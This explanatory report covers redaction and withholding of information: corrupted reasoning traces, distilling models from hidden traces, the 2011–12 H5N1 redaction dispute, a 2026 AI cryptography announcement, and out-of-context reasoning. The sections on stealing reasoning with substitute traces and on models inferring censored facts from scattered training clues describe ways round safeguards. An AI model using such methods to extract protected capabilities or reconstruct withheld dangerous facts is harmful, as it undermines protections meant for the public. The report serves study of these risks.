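The average of 81.7 per cent for swapped traces comes mostly from short problems. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30 per cent of those with eleven and 20 per cent of those with fifteen. On problems longer than those it had trained on, it did little better than if it had always answered 0. Training on swapped traces also gave slightly worse results than training without traces, whereas in the mazes it had given far better ones.

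A likely reason is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. It can work out a few operations internally, but for a longer chain it needs to write down intermediate results to use later. A trace about another problem does not record those results. This does not explain why swapped traces helped so much in the mazes, and the two studies varied different things. Valmeekam and colleagues tested swapped traces on new types of maze, but their test of longer searches used a model trained on correct traces. That model's accuracy fell from 67.8 per cent at familiar lengths to 16.2 per cent on the longest searches.

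The scrambled traces are closer to a partial redaction. The researchers shuffled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace. Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences, which contained about a fifth of the tokens, did not measurably lower the model's score. Scrambling the first 30 per cent lowered the score by 24 points on problems with 15 operations, but the model still scored three times as high as one trained without traces. The traces still contained all the names and values, so these results may not hold if a redactor removes them.

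Even when the model was trained only on correct traces, 31.6 per cent of its correct answers on problems with 23 operations came with an invalid trace. About half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, and their mistakes could be found only by comparing them with the problem. A correct final answer therefore does not guarantee that a model has restored a deleted step correctly.

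### Repairing damaged training with rewards

After learning to imitate traces, a student model can also be trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. In mathematics, a program can reward any attempt whose final answer is correct, whatever the trace contains.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai tested whether reinforcement learning could repair the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on bad traces. They introduced realistic mistakes into solutions to GSM8K problems and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data. Some versions had wrong calculations, while others left out an operation. As the share of damaged solutions rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the average score fell from 43.61 to 13.80 per cent. Reinforcement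 learning then raised it to about 60 per cent at every level of damage. The worst version finished only 1.83 points below the model that had started with correct solutions.

Misra and colleagues got a better result with an even smaller set of examples, fine-tuning the model on eight three-line traces that all contained false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, it scored 69.30 per cent, compared with 60.71 per cent for the model that had started with thousands of correct solutions and 35.00 per cent for one that had gone straight to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model learned how to lay out its reasoning from the examples and learned to reason correctly from the rewards.

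Some of the gap between 35 and 69 per cent may reflect how answers were presented. The marking program accepted answers only in an exact format, and the eight traces demonstrated that format. The main scores also counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. With 32 attempts, the model trained without the fine-tuning step solved 80.1 per cent of problems, and including that step added less than ten points. The study covers one small model and one set of problems.

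Misra and colleagues also gave the model information that the damaged traces lacked, because the rewards depended on thousands of correct answers. Training took 40,000 steps with eight attempts at each, or 320,000 attempts in total. A computer can quickly check that many arithmetic answers, but it would be much harder to make up for damaged traces if checking each answer required a physical test, such as firing a pot.

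Reinforcement learning does not necessarily restore the original reasoning either, though rewarding right answers can make up for a lost skill. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their maze models, the one trained on swapped traces rose from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent accuracy but still produced no valid traces. The model trained on correct traces from the second type of maze rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent accuracy, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

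### Withholding the whole trace

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often show users only the answer and a short summary of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the full traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much protection this gives. They collected questions, answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, and used another model to generate detailed substitute traces for them. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different combinations of these and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

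| What the student trained on | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.1% |
| Answers | 13.0% |
| Summaries and answers | 16.4% |
| Substitute traces generated from questions and answers | 47.2% |
| Substitute traces generated from questions, answers and summaries | 52.4% |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open model | 59.6% |

The difference between 16.4 and 52.4 per cent overstates how much the student learned from the substitutes, because training on the summaries and answers made the student worse. Training on worked solutions alone had a similar effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. The substitutes raised the student's score about ten points above its level before training, and the open model's own traces raised it more.

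The results varied between students. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.2 per cent before training, 76.0 per cent after training on the substitutes and 72.2 per cent after training on the open model's traces. Training on the substitutes lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 13.1 to 10.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 is about as good at these mathematics problems as GPT-5.4 mini, so the hidden traces added little to what was already public. Zhang and colleagues expect substitutes to be more useful when the hidden model is much stronger than any open one.

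A student can learn from a substitute trace that does not match the original, because most problems have more than one good solution method. For example, 17 × 24 can be worked out as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408, or as 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408. A student can learn how to break up a hard multiplication from either method. Knowing the answer also makes it easier to write a good trace, since any trace that does not end at 408 must contain a mistake.

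Zhang and colleagues could compare substitutes with originals only for DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. The substitutes from their more realistic test were about 81 per cent as long as the originals and scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with them. The Qwen student scored 71.8 per cent on MATH500 after training on the substitutes and 72.2 per cent after training on the originals. On a harder test of physics, chemistry and mathematics, it scored 36.3 per cent with the substitutes and 43.7 per cent with the originals.

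In a few cases the substitutes did better than the originals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the substitutes having fewer dead ends. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that dead ends and corrections are valuable in training. One of these differences, 74.1 against 72.2 per cent, amounts to about ten questions out of 500 and may be partly chance.

Withholding a trace can therefore protect a particular fact even when it fails to protect a skill. If the original trace for 17 × 24 used a secret shortcut, a substitute that adds 340 and 68 does not reveal the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how closely their substitutes resemble GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning. This doesn't matter for training a student, but it would matter to someone who wanted a specific detail from the hidden trace.

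### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Hiding traces also deprives honest users of a way to follow and check the model's work. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing people a rewritten trace that keeps the original's information but is harder for a student model to learn from. The method, PART, removes conversational phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it.

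The case for removing the phrases is that they have a large effect on training but contain almost no information for a reader. When the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the squared size of the correction to its raw scores is 1 − 2p plus the sum of the squares of all the tokens' probabilities. If the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many tokens, this is about (1 − p)². A probability of 0.9 gives a value of 0.01, while a probability of 0.1 gives 0.81, 81 times larger. Ding and colleagues found that student models gave words like "Hmm" unusually low probabilities, so these words produce large corrections.

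Moving the conclusions ahead of the working relies on that order being easier to read than to write. People are used to seeing a theorem before its proof, but a model that learns to write this way has to state each conclusion before writing out the working, which is difficult if the conclusion takes several steps to reach.

The rewriting lowered the scores of every student model in the study. A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 69.76 per cent on four tests of mathematics, programming and science after training on the original traces, and 63.65 per cent after training on the rewritten ones. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, its score fell from 54.17 to 46.88 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter student's average fell further, from 60.80 to 49.76 per cent.

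Ding and colleagues also asked 31 people to compare pairs of traces. Most considered the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, and the participants clearly preferred the rewritten traces to summaries. But they gave only their impressions and did not have to use the traces to find an error or solve a problem.

The new order may matter more than the missing phrases. When Li and colleagues deleted every sentence containing such phrases, scores fell by only 3.3 points, whereas shuffling all the steps lowered them by about ten. The students still learned a great deal. Ding and colleagues' student reached 46.88 per cent on AIME 2024 with rewritten traces, while a closely related 32-billion-weight model had scored 16.7 per cent before any training on traces.

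This kind of rewriting also doesn't protect a dangerous fact, because it is meant to keep all the information readable. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a method tries to prevent a skill from being copied by making visible reasoning hard to imitate, someone training a student model can ignore the published trace and generate a substitute from the question and answer. PART shares this weakness because it leaves the answer unchanged.

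## Publishing a result while withholding the method: the H5N1 papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. In 2011, it recommended that two scientific journals announce what two laboratories had achieved with a bird flu virus but leave out the details that would let anyone repeat it. A company that publishes a model's answers but hides its reasoning makes much the same choice. The journals never published the redacted versions, but the dispute produced a detailed record of the reasons for and against redaction. Many of the same questions came up again in December 2026, when two AI companies announced a discovery in cryptography without describing it.

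### The recommendation to redact

Ron Fouchier's laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each modified H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets to study how a virus might spread between people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) states that whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals had been uncertain until then.

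In autumn 2011 the US government asked the board to review both papers. In 2005 the board had reviewed work on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and supported open publication. This time it recommended publishing the conclusions without the experimental data that would let others repeat the experiments or produce the same viruses in another way. NSABB's later report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A H5N1 Research* (2012), calls that recommendation unprecedented.

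The board was worried about other ways of producing the viruses, so its redaction had to cover more than the method. A skilled laboratory that knew exactly what Fouchier and Kawaoka had made might have found its own way to make it. The redacted papers would therefore have lost part of the result too, leaving the news that such a virus was possible and what this meant for public health.

The board justified this by separating the warning from the means of causing harm. Governments and health agencies needed to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat so they could decide how closely to watch the virus and how to prepare for it. They could act on that warning without the specific findings, which the board feared would let someone with bad intentions create a dangerous virus.

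The journal editors agreed to consider redacted versions, but only if flu researchers and the people who monitor outbreaks could still get the full details. The US government began looking for a secure way to share them. Thirty-six leading flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause in this type of experiment in January 2012 and later extended it.

### The reversal of March 2012

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a technical meeting on the two studies in February 2012. Participants saw unpublished data, and the researchers clarified some of their findings. The group concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial ones quickly. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

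The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the revised papers, questioned the researchers and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority's main reason was that the revised papers did not appear to contain enough information to let anyone misuse the work in the near future. These members did not think the viruses described were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might help health agencies assess the risk from viruses found in animals and choose strains for vaccines. They feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health, and that this could damage the cooperation needed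 to prepare for a pandemic.

The six members in the minority believed that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near future, and that the modified viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, so focusing on the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. Surveillance at the time was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

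The vote was a limited reversal, because the board was judging revised papers with new information and still wanted to keep certain details out of print. It advised Fouchier not to add anything that would let others make a virus that was both highly dangerous and transmissible through the air. In its November report, NSABB acknowledged that the split reflected "informed but subjective judgments" about risks and benefits.

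*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence for his revised manuscript before he could send it to *Science*.

### Which objections concern reassembly

Critics of redaction argued that experts could infer the laboratories' approach. NSABB's own findings give this some support, since the board described the techniques in both studies as well known and expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. Two laboratories had also reached the same broad result separately. But repeating the research recovers the missing details by experiment, not by reasoning from the text. The details that the board wanted to remove were closer to experimental findings than to steps a reader could deduce, so an expert could guess the researchers' approach without knowing what they had found.

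Another objection was that much of the work was already public. Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and journalists had written about it before the board made its recommendation. Earlier accounts matter for reassembly because they give a reader more clues. In Charpentier and Lison's tests with masked documents, access to the unmasked original raised recovery far more than general background did. How much the earlier accounts would have helped with the H5N1 papers depends on whether they included the details that the board wanted to withhold or only the outcome and general approach. If they gave only the outcome, printing it again would have added little risk.

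The lack of a way to share the details with legitimate researchers is a science policy problem, and it would have been an objection to redaction even if nobody could ever have restored the missing text. By the March meeting, the government had still not found a secure mechanism for sharing them, and NSABB noted that many of the difficulties were legal. The better a redaction works, the more an honest researcher depends on another way to get the information. If vaccine researchers could easily fill the gaps themselves, they would not need a special channel, but the redaction would also keep little from anyone else with their training.

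The majority's concern about international cooperation was likewise about policy. The majority did not give as a reason that readers could complete a redacted paper. The finding that the revised papers were not "immediately enabling" applied to the full text. If the full text was safe to publish, there was no reason to redact it, and the board did not need to decide how easily readers could restore the missing details.

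The episode therefore gives strong evidence that redaction is hard to organise, but almost none about whether readers could have undone it. Nobody asked experts who had not seen the originals to fill in the redacted drafts, then compared their guesses with the missing text. No misuse of the full papers has come to light since 2012, but this does not settle the question, because misuse would also require a motive, a suitable laboratory and practical skill. Testing a current model on the redacted papers would be dangerous and would reveal little. The full versions have been public for over 14 years and may be in its training data, so it could answer correctly from memory. A fairer test would use a new paper on a harmless subject, with the deleted details unavailable anywhere else.

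The board's November report did come close to defining what such a test should measure. It listed four features of H5N1 research that might justify restricting publication:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
- Misuse would take little or no further information, and only expertise, technology and materials that are easy to obtain.

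The last feature can apply to a redacted paper as well as a complete one. Redaction is meant to leave the reader needing more information, and it fails if the reader can easily supply that information. NSABB told reviewers to allow for the rapid spread of technology when judging this. A reviewer today would have to treat a language model's knowledge as easy to obtain, and might need to revise the judgement whenever a better model came out. The report left open whether a study had to have all four features, and noted that one could be decisive if the possible harm was great enough.

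### What an announcement gives away

Readers of the redacted papers would still have learned that the experiment could succeed. Knowing this can help even without any clue to the method. In *The Starry Messenger* (1610), Galileo recalled hearing that someone in the Low Countries had built an instrument that made distant objects look close. He had not seen one, but he worked out how to build his own with a tube and two lenses. Spectacle makers already sold lenses, so he mainly learned from the report that there was a combination worth looking for.

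The effect can be calculated in a simple case. A baker has 20 flour blends that might make a flaky gluten-free croissant. She thinks there is a one in five chance that exactly one of them works, with each equally likely to be the one, and that otherwise none do. If p is the initial probability that a working blend exists and she has tried k blends without success, the chance that the next one works is p/(20 − pk). A rival bakery then announces that it has succeeded with one of the same 20 blends, without revealing which. The announcement raises p from 1/5 to 1.

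| Blends already tried | Chance that any blend works, no announcement | Chance that the next one works, no announcement | Chance that the next one works, after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 15 | 6% | 1.2% | 20% |
| 19 | 1% | 1.2% | 100% |

Without the announcement, each failure makes the baker doubt that a working blend exists, so her chance of success with the next one hardly rises. After the announcement, each failure shortens the list and her chance rises. If a batch costs £100 to test and a working blend is worth £1,500, she should never start without the announcement, because no batch has an expected return above about £19. Once she knows that one of the blends works, she needs 10.5 batches on average, which cost £1,050 and leave an average profit of £450.

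In the units used earlier for masked names, the news that a blend works carries log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability bakers had given it of working. That is 2.3 bits if they gave it a one in five chance, but only 0.15 if they were already 90 per cent sure. Announcements therefore help imitators most when they surprise experts. The H5N1 result was a surprise, as the board pointed out, and the surprise also made it valuable as a warning. A redaction could not have kept that information from imitators without also keeping it from health agencies.

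Knowing that a solution exists is of limited help when there are too many possibilities to search. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2 to the power 90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 must be the product of smaller numbers, although the calculation does not reveal them. It takes only a few tries to find 7 × 13. For a number hundreds of digits long, the same kind of test can prove that factors exist even when finding them is impractical.

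Real announcements also tend to contain more than the fact of success. They may include who succeeded, with what tools, and which possibilities the discovery does not affect, and each of these details can shorten the search.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In their statement of 5 December 2026 on weaknesses in internet cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with an AI model, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas publishing the December methods would have put working systems at risk.

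The companies' statement nevertheless contains several clues. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which rules out ordinary programming mistakes. They add that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They also say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind many of those methods. The public needed this reassurance, but it also helps anyone looking for the weaknesses narrow their search. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the difficulty as warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

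Outsiders had started drawing inferences three days earlier. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to the new standards. Its guidance listed algorithms to look for and still allowed some older ones in certain roles. The same day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the guidance with the agency's standing advice and concluded that one widely used group of algorithms was probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed.

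Ryan Hurst, another security specialist, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the older algorithms that remained acceptable, so we would expect them on the new list whether or not anyone had found a new attack. A clue can help us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Hurst thought no one could tell from the public wording which explanation was right.

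In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin took the guidance's continued approval of one older method as a sign that AI had made no progress on the mathematical problem behind it. He also mentioned that AI might have proved the problem to be inherently hard, in which case an outsider would see the same approval.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected these inferences along with remarks from people who might have had inside information. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported a tip that agreed with Valsorda's reading, while the head of one internet company advised people to assume that more algorithms were affected. Soghoian notes that these remarks may or may not draw on private knowledge. They also concern only which algorithms are weak. Even if Valsorda is right, he has recovered something like a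 masked name, not the attack itself.

Knowing a likely target still helps someone with a capable model, because they can focus their computing time on it. Attacks are also often easier to check in cryptography than in biology. An attacker can often try a proposed way of breaking a code on a small example and use a program to check immediately whether it recovered the right key. An announcement that narrows the search therefore helps an attacker more in cryptography than it would if every guess required months of laboratory work.

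Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could do the same without seeing either method. But both companies have unusually strong models that they have not released, so this is better evidence about close competitors than about the public. One of two people who spoke to Reuters, in a report Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, withholding the method may delay others by months at most.

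A delay of a few months could still be useful, because operators already have new standards to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. The H5N1 board also suggested that it might make sense to delay a finding until countermeasures were ready. But a delay does less for messages that an adversary has already recorded, because changing the algorithm later will not protect existing copies. Bellovin explains that the NSA worries about adversaries who store encrypted messages now to read them decades later, since some government secrets must be kept for 75 years or more.

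Withholding details has also made it harder for legitimate users to respond. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography standards, issued a statement on 3 December that did not name the affected algorithms. Soghoian fears the resulting panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that cost more and knock important systems offline. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. This resembles the journals' demand in 2011 that outbreak researchers have access to the full H5N1 data. However, a public explanation would also reach adversaries.

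The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose view the companies cited, accepts that researchers may need to withhold a discovery while others assess and repair the damage. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that.

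### Controls before there is anything to redact

American policy on risky biology has moved towards dealing with the danger before anyone writes a paper. The board argued in 2012 that it was far too late to start once a manuscript was finished. A US policy issued that March required federal agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous agents and to agree on plans to reduce the risks. If a plan was not enough, an agency could ask the researchers to redact their publications voluntarily, consider classifying the work, or refuse or end funding.

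In May 2024 the White House replaced this and later policies with a single policy due to take effect a year later. It requires researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects and plan how to manage them, including how to communicate the results responsibly. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until the new policy was ready. The deadline fell in early September 2025, so the 2024 policy shows the general approach but may no longer be in force.

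These measures work mainly through funding and oversight of the research. None gives the government general power to make a journal cut details from an unclassified paper. On that point, little has changed since 2011, when the board could only recommend redaction and the journals were free to set conditions.

Cryptography may come under stricter control. Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, demand a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do with AI models in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

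Limiting the models addresses a problem that redaction leaves open, because someone who knows that an attack exists may be able to find it without seeing the withheld text. But the limits would bind only the companies that accept them. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would carry on with research that Americans could not do. The two sources said that the pause had frustrated cryptographers and AI researchers, and one of them said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. Geo News reported that, as of 7 December 2026, it was unclear whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

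## Inferring an omitted fact from clues spread across training documents

The security specialists who tried to guess which algorithms worried the NSA compared public documents and wrote down their reasoning. A language model can sometimes combine clues during training without writing anything down. If thousands of documents each contain a little evidence about a fact, the model may learn the fact even though none of them states it. Deleting every direct statement of the fact would then not stop the model from learning it. Government lawyers have long made a similar argument about human readers in secrecy cases.

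Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without any of that reasoning appearing in the model's context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). Suppose someone asks a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. If it correctly names Camilo José Cela, it has presumably combined the facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. Researchers often can't be sure that a model did this rather than memorising the answer, so they look for questions that nobody is likely to have asked before.

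The Nobel example is deductive, since the answer follows from two facts that the model has read. In the inductive form, which matters more for redaction, a model learns something from many separate observations. *Connecting the Dots* defines the problem using a hidden value, z. One process that depends on z generates the training documents, D, and another such process generates the test questions, Q. None of the documents states z, and the questions take a different form from anything in D. The model trains on D and then answers Q with none of the documents in its prompt, so it can do well only if it learned z during training. In a redacted training set, z would be the removed fact, D the remaining documents, and Q the questions a user might ask about that fact.

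### Locating an unnamed city

In the best-known experiment, z is the identity of a city. The training documents give a code for the city, such as City 50337, and its distances from known places. Suppose City 50337 is 5,840 km from New York. It could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around New York. If it is also 9,710 km from Tokyo, it must lie where that circle crosses a second one around Tokyo, either at Paris or at a point in the open Pacific south-west of Mexico. A third distance, 3,210 km from Cairo, leaves only Paris, because the Pacific point is about 14,600 km from Cairo.

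The same reasoning works as algebra. Think of the hidden city and a known city as arrows of length 1 from the centre of the Earth, x and a. If d is the distance between them over the surface and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, then their dot product is

x · a = cos(d/R)

Each distance therefore gives one linear equation in the three coordinates of x. Two equations define a line, which usually cuts the Earth's surface at two points. A third equation narrows these to a single point, unless all three known cities lie on one great circle (a circle that divides the globe into equal halves).

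None of these distances identifies Paris by itself, so a censor who checked the documents one at a time would find nothing to remove. Background knowledge can also replace a clue. The distances from New York and Tokyo fit only two places, Paris and a point in the Pacific, so anyone who knows there are no cities in that part of the ocean doesn't need a third distance.

### Five cities and ten fine-tuned models

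The researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random codes. For each hidden city, they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They wrote five versions of a question about the distance to each known city and five about its direction, which makes 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparisons with the other hidden cities and with itself added 45 more per hidden city, for a total of 25,225.

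They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so that the model could not match exact figures it had memorised in pre-training. Even so, someone who averaged out the errors over 500 known cities could in principle place the hidden one to within about ten kilometres, so the documents contained far more evidence than was needed to name a large city.

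Ten copies of GPT-3.5, each fine-tuned with different codes, named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. The baseline was how often a model gave the same answer regardless of the code in the question. A model that always named one of the five cities but ignored the code would score 20 per cent. The fine-tuned models could also use what they had learned to answer questions about food, which no training example had mentioned. Given five dishes, one from the hidden city's country and four from nearby countries, they assigned the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

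The models' distance estimates were rough, with an average error of 283 km for new cities at least 2,000 km away. The models did worse on nearer cities, probably because the training data included almost no short distances.

The models were also strongly biased toward famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, about 350 km away, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. With errors of up to 200 km, a single distance from a place in line with both cities would usually rule out Istanbul, so the models were not locating the city from the distances alone. The researchers chose five large, well-known cities to avoid this problem, so the 56 per cent figure applies to answers the models were already inclined to give.

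GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. GPT-4o did better, but still worse than the fine-tuned models. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues with invented celebrities, by contrast, prompting worked far better than fine-tuning. The results may differ because finding a city from distances takes calculation, and the researchers did not let the models write out any working. The task is much easier for a model that can write out the equations above.

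### Coins, functions and odd sums

The four other tasks in *Connecting the Dots* show how uneven the ability was. In one, the hidden value was a coin's bias, and each document reported a single flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent accuracy. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline at saying which side a coin favoured but failed to tell biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did well at both. When they had to choose between 70 and 80 per cent, all the models leaned towards 80, whatever the coin's true bias. But the copies trained on an 80 per cent coin leaned further, so the flips had left a detectable trace of the answer even though the models' stated choices were often wrong. Using this difference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4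 by the coin they had trained on.

In another task, 19 simple functions had random names. GPT-3.5 had to work out from examples, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6, that a function divided by three and rounded down. It could write correct definitions for most of the functions but struggled with those that combined two operations, such as 3x + 2. Some differences are hard to explain. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign of having learned x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3. When it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 per cent, even though it had trained on examples of this with other functions.

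In a third task, eight hidden variables each had the value 0 or 1, and the documents showed only whether sums of four to six of them were odd or even. One such sum usually gives no information about any particular variable, because a change in one value can be offset by a change in another. GPT-3.5 still gave the right values an average probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results were similar for Llama 3, an open model.

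In the remaining task, each document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of two functions, with no label to link examples of the same function. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick out both functions from a list of five, it did only somewhat better than the baseline and still poorly. This suggests that a label like City 50337, or a placeholder that stays the same across redacted documents, may help a model connect related clues.

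GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models; they left out the functions task because of its cost. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training exercise itself, so it inferred more from equally good predictions. This hints that the ability grows as models improve, but the two models may also have differed in design and in how OpenAI fine-tuned them. In 2024, the researchers described out-of-context reasoning as unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models.

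### What later studies found

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a newer but fairly small open model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. When they fine-tuned every layer, the model almost completely failed to name the hidden cities or describe the functions. When they fine-tuned just one well-chosen layer, it did well on the function 3x + 2 and had some success with cities. They suspect that training every layer let the model memorise the examples instead. Whether a model connects the clues can therefore depend on technical choices unrelated to how informative the clues are.

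Fine-tuning the single layer added nearly the same direction, or its exact opposite, to the model's internal state regardless of the text it was reading. Researchers call such a fixed addition a steering vector. Training one steering vector from scratch, and adding it only where the code name appeared, worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues propose that the model already has an internal representation of a concept such as Tokyo, which it uses to answer many kinds of questions, and that training on the clues steers it towards that representation.

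If that is right, the model mostly learns which known thing the clues describe. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) provides some support by showing that even a very small model has a rough map of the world. The researchers used the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B to predict the locations of cities left out of the fitting, accounting for 62 per cent of the variation in latitude and 66 per cent in longitude. But the explanation is incomplete. Wang and colleagues calculated the vector that would turn the model's representation of a code name into its representation of the real city or function, and the vectors that training produced looked very different. Repeating the training with a different random start also gave a different vector.

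Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, invented three chatbots that a model could not have known about from pre-training. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of all three, with no sample replies. They then put sample replies from one chatbot in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name. To answer, it had to find the description in its training that best explained the replies, a form of reasoning called abduction.

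Only GPT-4o did this reliably, and only for Pangolin. After seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to call itself Axolotl. But when Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies with more and more of these words, it adopted this behaviour more strongly if it had already been trained on descriptions of Axolotl. This task was easier in one respect than recovering a censored fact, because the training documents stated each chatbot's name and behaviour outright.

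None of these experiments used a model close to today's best. For newer models, the clearer evidence of progress is on deductive questions like the one about Taylor Swift. In tests that Ryan Greenblatt published in 2025, recent models combined two or three facts without writing out any steps. Evans describes these tests as a notable update on earlier work, but this task is still very different from inferring an unstated fact from thousands of documents.

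### From City 50337 to a censored fact

Conditions in the city experiment were close to ideal for the model. Each hidden city had over 5,000 examples, nearly all of them informative, with errors that cancelled out on average. All the examples for a city used the same code, and the instructions stated, in both training and testing, that each code stood for a real city. The clues to a censored fact would be much more scattered. They might be few, vague or wrong, use different words for the same thing, and lie among billions of unrelated sentences. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer dangerous knowledge this way. They added that the greater variety of pre-training data might make the inference harder but could also help.

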